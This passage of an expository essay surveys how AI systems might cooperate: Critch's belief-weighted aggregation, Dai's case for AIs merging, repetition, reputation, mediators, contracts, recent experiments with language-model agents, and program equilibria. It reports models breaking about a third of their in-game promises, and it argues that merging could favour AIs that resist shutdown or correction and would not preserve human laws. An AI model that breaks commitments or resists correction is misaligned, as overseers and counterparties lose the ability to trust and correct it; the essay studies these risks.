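The assumption of shared beliefs is harder to drop. Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* that a group whose members' beliefs and utilities both differ enough cannot satisfy the Pareto principle while maximising expected utility, unless one member is in effect a dictator.

Dai gives an example in which merging fails for this reason. Two AIs find a locked safe, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its combination, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of only 0.45. Trying either would be worth only 1.35, so it would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

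Critch's solution keeps the parties' beliefs separate and lets the weights change. In an example he also uses with Russell, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

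No robot with fixed weights would do this. If *w* is Alice's weight, giving her the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the whole cake if *w* is below one third, gives it to Alice if *w* is above two thirds, and halves it if *w* is in between, whatever the cake's colour. To carry out the deal that both prefer, it must change the weights after looking at the cake.

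Critch proves that any Pareto-optimal policy has to change them in a particular way. When the system observes *o*, each party's weight becomes proportional to its old weight times the probability that the party gave to *o*:

new *w*₁ = *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) / (*w*₁*P*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*))

Suppose two parties start with equal weights. The first gives an event a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.2, and the event happens. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.10, so the new weights are about 0.82 and 0.18. After a second event with the same probabilities, they become 0.95 and 0.05. If the first event had not happened, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.40, and the second party's weight would have risen to 0.89. In the cake example, seeing red raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

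The proof starts with how each party values a policy before the system starts. For each possible observation *o*, the party multiplies the probability it assigns to *o* by the utility it would then expect, and it adds the results. In the weighted total, party 1's expected utility after *o* is therefore multiplied by *w*₁*P*₁(*o*), and party 2's by *w*₂*P*₂(*o*). The system can plan a separate response to each observation, so its best response to *o* uses those multipliers as weights. If the parties share the same beliefs, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are always equal, so their relative weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

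Critch's rule uses the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, but applies it to how much weight the system gives each party's goals rather than to an agent's beliefs. The system also keeps using each party's own beliefs, updated on the evidence, to judge what would serve that party. If a party gave zero probability to something that happens, it permanently loses all its weight.

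Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system that follows the rule. It moved around a grid on behalf of two simulated principals, each of whom wanted it to reach a different goal. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second that one move in five would fail. In a world where moves never failed, the system first headed for the second principal's goal. The second principal had given each success a probability of only 0.8, so eight successes in a row shifted the ratio of the weights by a factor of about six in the first principal's favour, and the system turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the very first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight immediately dropped to zero.

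### A bet that both parties expect to win

Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 27 from their deal, 54 in total. But the robot will give the whole cake to one of them, so their actual utilities will add up to 30 whatever the cake's colour, compared with 40 if it halved the cake. Their expected utilities add up to more than 30 only because they disagree about how likely the cake is to be red. If they agreed on that probability, the total would be 30, so at least one of them would expect no more than 15.

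Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In Dietrich's example, all the citizens of a state want it to leave a union. Some want more contact with the wider world and others want isolation, and each group thinks leaving will bring what it wants. Their agreement is a doubtful reason for the state to leave.

Economists have therefore looked for rules that give less force to such agreements. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to choices that depend only on events whose probabilities everybody agrees on. A group can then maximise expected utility using a weighted average of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. Dietrich objects that averaging beliefs makes a group handle new evidence inconsistently, because its probabilities can depend on whether it averages before or after the members learn something. Combining beliefs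 with a geometric mean avoids this.

Dietrich illustrates both methods with two gentlemen who want to fight a duel because each is 85 per cent sure of winning. The first values winning at 1 and dying at −5, the second values winning at 1 and dying at 0, and both value not fighting at 0. If the group averages their utilities and combines their beliefs by either method, it calls off the duel, even though both want to fight.

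A government advising the gentlemen might well prefer that result, but it is less useful to parties that must consent before a joint system can exist. If the system ignored a bet that both parties wanted, each would think it was giving something up by joining, and they could make the bet separately anyway. Critch's rule therefore fits voluntary deals better, even though an outsider can see that somebody will be disappointed.

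A party should also ask why the other side wants to bet. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned whatever they can from their disagreement. He considers this unrealistic when, for example, Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not. Alice might then do better by trading some of her weight for his information. Critch leaves open how to arrange such a trade.

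Once the evidence shows which principal has lost the bet, that principal may want to quit. Desai and colleagues estimated this temptation by simulating how much reward the losing principal would still expect at each step. In the world without slips, the second principal's estimate stayed high until the system changed direction, then fell sharply. In the world with slips, the first principal could tell after one move that the system would never reach that principal's goal. The simulated principals could not leave, so Desai and colleagues measured the motive to break the deal but not how often real parties would break it. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Sharing control does not remove this commitment problem if each party can still withdraw its money, staff or computers.

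### Merging instead of trading

A party that has handed over everything to a merged agent cannot withdraw. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates others, because the owners have to monitor managers and employees who have their own interests.

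Two AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and property to it. They would need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal, since it would then have no private interests to watch for. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge in this way until only one was left. Agents that can modify themselves could do the same by all adopting the combined goal, if someone they trust enforces the change. Dai noted that this process might stop at two groups, since no third party would remain to supervise the last merger.

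Dai extended the argument to companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). The cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than the company does, which limits its size. Workers that shared one set of goals could lift that limit.

If merging is as easy as Dai expects, it would affect people too. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, and so would not have that reason to preserve ours.

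Merging could also put safer systems at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals apparently cannot merge with one that does not, because the merged system could not both accept and refuse such changes. If merging brings large advantages, developers would be under pressure to build systems that people cannot correct. Both arguments depend on merging being practical.

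### What the parties would have to know

A joint system needs information about what each party wants and believes, and the parties may lie. Critch notes that Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without a deal so that Bob offers her a higher weight. Parties could also misstate their beliefs, which can benefit them even in the cake example. Suppose the initial weights stay equal, and Bob claims to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake is green, his weight rises to 0.83 and he gets all of it. If it is red, Alice's weight rises only to 0.64, which is below two thirds, so the robot halves the cake. Bob, who is really 90 per cent sure of green, now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Alice expects 18, which is less than the 20 she would get from splitting the cake equally.

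Economists have studied for decades how to design rules that make honesty in each party's interest. Critch suggests starting from their work but does not offer a version of his rule that does this.

Today's AI systems may be unable to state their goals even if they want to be honest. A 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, opens with the objection that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so proposing that they merge utility functions is not much better than proposing that humans do. The objector also compares AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans.

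Dai replied that he expects AIs that keep improving themselves to end up with explicit values, because such values are harder for others to manipulate, less likely to drift and easier to coordinate around. He added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor that embodies it. Another participant suggested running both neural networks side by side, having each score how good a situation is, and adding the scores.

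That last proposal doesn't require finding a goal inside either network, but each network could gain by inflating its numbers, and the numbers might not match what it pursues when it acts. Dai's second reply seems stronger, because parties can agree on how a successor should behave without first writing down everything they value.

They would still have to check that the successor turned out as agreed. In 2008 Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI was running, since the parties could watch the new system being built. He may be right about a program whose goal is written into its code. But a neural network's goals come from training, and someone who watched all of it would know which examples and rewards the developers had used without knowing what goals the network had learned from them. A later section covers methods that might help.

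### Negotiating a successor's specification

AI developers already write *model specifications*, documents that describe how a model should behave, what it should value and whose instructions should take priority. Several parties could negotiate a specification for a model and then train it together. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things advanced AIs might bargain over, alongside computing power and legal settlements.

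In DiGiovanni's model, each agent tells the other what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail, which is its outside option. If the demands are compatible, the agents carry out the deal. Otherwise, each takes its outside option. If the parties were negotiating a specification, the demands would concern what the document contains, and the outside option might be for each party to train its own successor. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility or can inspect each other's source code, so the model could apply to systems closer to today's than those in Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems.

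The parties could also negotiate over cases instead of numbers. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, for example, could list which species their successor must protect and which kinds of suffering it should reduce first. If they disagreed about whether an intervention would damage ecosystems, they could specify a test and whose priorities should prevail after each result. This would be a rough, readable version of Critch's shifting weights. But no list covers every case, so the successor would have to interpret the wording in conflicts the parties had not foreseen. They might therefore also bargain over how it should settle ambiguities.

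DiGiovanni also suggests that a developer could put strong norms of impartiality into a specification that others can audit. The system would then already have limits on how it bargains when it meets any particular opponent. But auditing the specification alone would not show whether training had made the system follow it. DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information. Real negotiators could not rely on either assumption, and a party that doubted the training or suspected the other side of hiding information might still prefer to build its own system.

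## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Parties that keep separate systems can still cooperate if each would lose more than it gains by defecting. Human societies have long made defection unprofitable in four ways: dealing with the same partners repeatedly, keeping records of how people behave, delegating to a trusted third party, and signing contracts. None of these requires an agent to read another agent's code or care about its goals. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how each works, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner).

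### Playing again with the same partner

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each cooperates until either defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. It is a severe form of *direct reciprocity*, in which players respond to how their partner has treated them.

If both players follow it, each gets 2 in every round. Counting later rounds by the chance that they happen, this is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

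2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/2. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. With a 30 per cent chance, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so both players defect from the start.

Repetition sustains cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, because no later round would remain in which to punish them. Defecting one round earlier would then carry no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first, so the players would never cooperate.

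Permanent punishment also means that a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by accident in any round, they have only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 rounds without an accident. Tit-for-tat, which did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, is more forgiving. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. But after a single accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting against each other, and each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2.

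### Reputation among changing partners

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Other agents can still punish the defector if they know what happened. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes this as *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others. This requires agents to keep assessing one another and sharing the results.

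The simplest record, called image scoring, counts every cooperation as good and every defection as bad, which gives agents a reason not to punish defectors. Suppose A meets B, whose record shows only defections, and after each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another. If A defects, it gets 1 now, but later partners see the defection on its record and defect against it, so it gets 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5. If A cooperates, it gets 0 now but keeps a clean record and gets 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 8. A therefore cooperates and lets B exploit it. If every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes B, and B gets 3 in every round.

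The problem disappears if the record also shows whom A defected against. Later partners can then see that B was a known defector and excuse A, so defecting against B brings A 1 + 8 = 9, more than the 8 it would get by cooperating. The *standing* norm, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, works this way. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who also has good standing. An agent that cheats a good partner gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, so cooperation again holds when δ is at least 1/2.

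The standing norm requires a lot of information. To judge A's defection against B, a partner must know B's standing, which depends on the standing of the agents B defected against, and so on back to the first round.

Groups add another difficulty, because an agent cannot punish one member of a group without hurting the others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that all the evolutionarily stable norms that sustain cooperation in its model of group games share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". One member with a bad reputation can therefore stop everyone in the group from cooperating.

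### Mediators

A *mediator* is a third party with a published rule that acts for whoever delegates to it. Suppose its rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

| Game with a mediator | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
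| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, because the mediator cooperates only when both players delegate. If the opponent cooperates or defects directly, a player who delegates gets the same payoff as it would by defecting. If the opponent also delegates, the player gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

A mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated to it would not help. The other player could decline to delegate, defect and get a payoff of 3, so delegating would be no better than cooperating in the original game.

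### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement under which anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5.

| Game with a contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, cooperating now brings 2 and defecting brings 1.5. If the opponent defects, cooperating brings 1.5, while defecting brings 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a player no longer needs to guess what the other will do. Any payment above 1 has this effect. Since both players then cooperate, neither pays, and each gets 2 instead of the 1 they would get without a contract.

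The contract has to bind both sides. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that the players cannot reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can only promise payments unilaterally.

Contracts can also produce outcomes that the other mechanisms cannot. Suppose one agent can choose between an action that gives it 1 and the other agent nothing, and an action that gives it nothing and the other agent 10. Without a contract, it will choose the first. If the other agent commits to paying 5 for the second action, both end up with 5, which was not a possible outcome of the original game. This works only if the parties can transfer something they both value. Money usually qualifies, but an object that only one of them values may not.

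### How language models use the four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about all four mechanisms. It applies to any game in which some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does. With a mediator or a contract, the players can get those better payoffs in equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or reputation, provided that another round is likely enough and the reputation record is complete.

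The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that no player would want to change strategy at any point, even after someone has defected. Threats are therefore worth carrying out. In each proof, the players do their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, they all go back to the old equilibrium. For records that show only a partner's own past games, Tewolde and colleagues proved a weaker result, in which players may rely on threats they would not want to carry out.

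Cooperation is possible by the theorem, but not guaranteed. Under all four mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect in every round and refuse any contract.

The researchers tested AI agents on four dilemmas. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a small version of the undercutting game described earlier, with prices from 2 to 5. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns. In a public goods game, each of three players can put one unit into a pool, which then grows by half and is shared equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so contributing is a loss unless it changes what others do.

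The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximise its own points and saw neutral labels in place of the actions' names. In the repetition and reputation games, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is enough for punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting, because a defector punished for three rounds loses on average at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, compared with a gain of 1.

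For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and voted on all the proposals, and the agents then played under the winning design. Every possible combination of models played together three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. The experiment involved more than 50,000 decisions.

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The table gives average scores over the four dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

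| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not available |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.32 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The "selection" column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Selection removes the remaining cooperators when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removes the models that use the mechanism badly, and almost all the models left cooperate. For example, in the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 did second best while all models were equally common, because it profited from weak opponents, but it was second worst by the end of the simulation. The result for repetition is the most striking because repetition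 needs no enforcer.

Changing partners every round cut the score from 0.59 to 0.32 or less, although according to the theorem reputation is as powerful as repetition. In theory, agents need the fuller record to judge a defection fairly, but giving it to them made the result slightly worse. In the undercutting game, agents with reputations earned less on average than agents with no mechanism.

The agents' behaviour in the reputation games suggests why. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, but reputation can sustain cooperation only if a good record brings better treatment. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models may have trouble using long histories, and a few defectors can make every later judgement harder.

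Contracts and mediation required less of the agents, because one good proposal was often enough and the others only had to recognise it and vote for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. After selection removed such models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

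The ranking varied by game. In the trust game, where mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player, agents averaged 9.3 with repetition, 8.8 with mediation and 8.7 with contracts. Agents found it hard to write a good contract for that game because the two players have different roles. An agent can also score highly under contracts by collecting payments instead of cooperating. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it.

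In these experiments, the software carried out every mediator's rule and every payment exactly as written, so the agents did not have to arrange enforcement themselves. The experiments therefore show which mechanisms models from 2024 and 2025 could use in small games, but not whether anyone could provide those mechanisms in practice.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Real agreements are harder to write than a contract that sets a payment for each of two actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CT-Bench, a board game in which two agents cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares. To step on a square, an agent must give up a chip of that colour, and each agent starts with chips of only one colour. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and one that doesn't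 scores nothing.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves but can break these promises. This creates a commitment problem, because a player who controls the last squares before the goal may need the other's help early on and have no reason to return it later. Across the six models tested, players failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen3 models.

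Before play began, the agents could negotiate one of three kinds of contract. The first listed the squares each player would pay for, and the game's software enforced it automatically. The second covered the same kind of deal, but the contract was the negotiation itself, in ordinary language, and a separate language model interpreted it whenever a player moved. In the third, players promised each other a share of their points for finishing.

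On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract about squares, and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language. Errors by the model that interpreted the ordinary-language contracts do not explain the drop, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, while the two players together needed help with four. They had to trade for the rest, and agents with ordinary-language contracts traded much less. When these agents declined a trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for agents with coded contracts. An incomplete agreement can apparently do harm by making the parties think that they have settled everything.

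The agents did worst on asymmetric boards, where Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips. Trade can produce large gains on such a board. Suppose that without a trade, Red would finish by a shortest route and get 70 points, while Blue would get nothing. If Red gives Blue one chip, worth 5 points, and Blue gives Red 10 points after finishing, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules would both give Red some of the gain.

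On asymmetric boards, no model reached a deal without contracts that left both players better off than playing alone. Contracts raised the success rate to only 6 to 10 per cent, depending on the type. Coded contracts about squares raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise Red's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot routes that a better contract would have opened for Red, and settled for terms that looked balanced. In 49 per cent of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, even though Red needed no help.

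Part of the difficulty came from having to rely on promises. When players could swap chips immediately, both beat their solo scores on 20 per cent of asymmetric boards even without a contract. When GPT-4.1 negotiated over points, Red secured a net promise of 12.9 points if the players could see each other's positions and chips, but only 5.1 if they could not. A strong party has trouble deciding how much to ask for when it cannot see how much the other depends on it.

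The experiment paired each model only with copies of itself, and most models played each board once. It shows that contracts can help agents keep a deal, but agents still need to find one worth signing. A party that could do well alone will have little reason to join if its agent cannot find such a deal.

### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

All four mechanisms work by changing incentives, so they depend on agents that respond to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game first designed to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool does not reach 120, they all lose their remaining units with probability *p*.

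An equal share of the target is 20, so if everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/2, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing when *p* is lower and exactly 120 when it is higher.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, five recent models from different companies, each played with copies of themselves. All except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. When the risk was zero, contributing could help nobody, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. Claude contributed 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4.

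Tewolde and colleagues observed constant defection, but they had told agents to maximise their own points, whereas the basic prompt here never stated a goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk dropped to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok's hardly changed. The same model can therefore look generous or selfish depending on a few words in the deployer's instructions.

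Even with a stated goal, most models did not adjust to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was only 10 per cent. Extreme caution could explain this, but not contributions made after the target had become impossible to reach. In games with the basic prompt and five scripted partners who never contributed, Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 11 units in this way. When asked separately, several models could identify which strategy earned more, yet they played the same way.

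Cooperation based on habit can also fail suddenly. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Theory predicts defection in a known final round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, defecting made little sense when the risk was high, because Qwen could lose everything it had saved if the group fell 2 units short.

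Selection did not always help either. Within any one group, whoever contributes least ends up with the most, so selection favoured Qwen when the whole population was a single group of six and agents copied those who earned more. At a risk of 90 per cent, selection lowered the rate of reaching the target to 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents that made their own groups fail now competed with members of successful ones. The benefit of selection in the earlier experiment may therefore depend on agents competing across a large population.

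### Agents that can be copied or renamed

Repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents have stable identities, because an agent that can change its name can escape its record. Suppose agents can change names without penalty and everyone trusts newcomers. An agent can then defect, rename itself and defect again, getting a payoff of 3 in every round while honest agents get 2.

Communities can respond by distrusting newcomers. Suppose established agents defect against anyone in their first round under a new name, and the newcomer must cooperate in that round to earn their trust. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, an established agent that defects gets 3 now and 0 as a newcomer in the next round. If it stays honest, it gets 2 now and 2 with probability 0.8, or 3.6 on average. Defecting is no longer the better choice, but every honest newcomer first has to accept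 a payoff of 0. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls abandoning a bad record "whitewashing", and describes the initial loss to newcomers as an inherent social drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to replace.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the same problem in markets where AI agents sell services. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also gives it access to more of other people's money. The agent stays honest if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what it could take. This is already a practical problem. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives AI agents public registries for identity and reputation, but anyone can create another identity at little cost.

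Because AI agents are easy to copy, one owner can also run many at once and have them praise each other or criticise competitors, which is known as a Sybil attack. Copying also makes it unclear what a record should be attached to. If it belongs to the model, everyone who uses that model shares one reputation, even though Claude's behaviour in the climate game changed completely with its instructions. If it belongs to a single running copy, the owner can escape a bad record by shutting that copy down and starting another. Wyse and colleagues note that agents people can start and stop at will may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs.

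Attaching an agent's record to its owner would solve much of this, because a company or state persists when its agents do not. It would also give a short-lived agent a reason to care about later rounds, at least if it pursues its owner's interests. But somebody has to verify who owns each agent. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) reports that existing work has not fully solved the problem of linking an agent's user, its code and the party responsible for it. An AI system that acts for nobody would have no owner to hold responsible.

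Even if identities were reliable, someone would still have to judge each system's behaviour. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* finds that current language models are too forgiving when they decide who deserves a good reputation, so exploiters could prosper in a system that relied on these models as judges.

Mediators and contracts depend much less on identity than repetition and reputation do. If each player deposits 1.5 before the game, and a third party gives a defector's deposit to the other player, the contract works even between strangers who will never meet again. An agent can't escape the penalty by changing its name, because it has already paid the deposit. Gatta and colleagues find a similar role for deposits in agent markets, though they warn that tying up money also makes honest business more expensive.

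Deposits require an enforcer who can hold the money, see what each agent did and resist being bribed or overruled. A mediator must also control every action that matters. If a company lets a mediator control one pricing agent but secretly runs a copy that undercuts the agreed price, the mediator's rule no longer protects the other side. Courts, banks and online platforms can often fill these roles within a country, but rival states may have no one to fill them.

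## Programs that read each other before they act

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts depend on things that rival AI systems may lack, such as a shared future, a lasting identity or a trusted enforcer. But AI systems are software, so their owners could show each other the code. An agent could then commit to cooperating if and only if the other agent's code shows that it will cooperate too.

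Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to donate. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and, we can assume, cares nothing about the other town's streets. If both donate to fighting global warming, each values the result at 40,000. If both clean their own streets, each values it at 30,000. If only one donates to fighting global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 added to every payoff, then multiplied by 10,000. The funds cannot rely on repetition, because this is the last of their money. But suppose AI systems manage both funds, and each fund has published its system's code to satisfy its donors.

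### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players receive the usual payoffs for those actions. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, though others had studied it since the 1980s. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that, besides ordinary software, the programs could represent institutions with public rules, or prompts that language models carry out.

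The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. It is not an equilibrium in the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because there a player can defect without changing what the opponent does.

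This equilibrium fails if the two programs differ at all, even in ways that do not affect what they do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one player adding a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, which makes the two programs defect against each other. Systems from different developers would almost never match exactly, and even the two funds might need different code for their different causes.

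A player could give its program a list of other acceptable programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. They wanted programs that could determine whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. Running the other program to see what it does fails if both programs try it, because A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

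### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid this loop with a program called FairBot, which reasons about the other program's code instead of running it. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

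When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is harder to see from the code. Each FairBot will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so these systems can express statements such as "this program cooperates" and "this statement has a proof". By the theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

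If the system is consistent, it cannot prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every statement S. When S is 0 = 1, which is false, the implication amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, in other words that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

To apply the theorem, let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

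1. Suppose that S has a proof. Then there is a proof that each FairBot cooperates with the other.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other and therefore cooperates, so S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the system can carry out this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
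5. Since a proof exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical. FairBots also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages and, under some conditions, when they use different proof systems.

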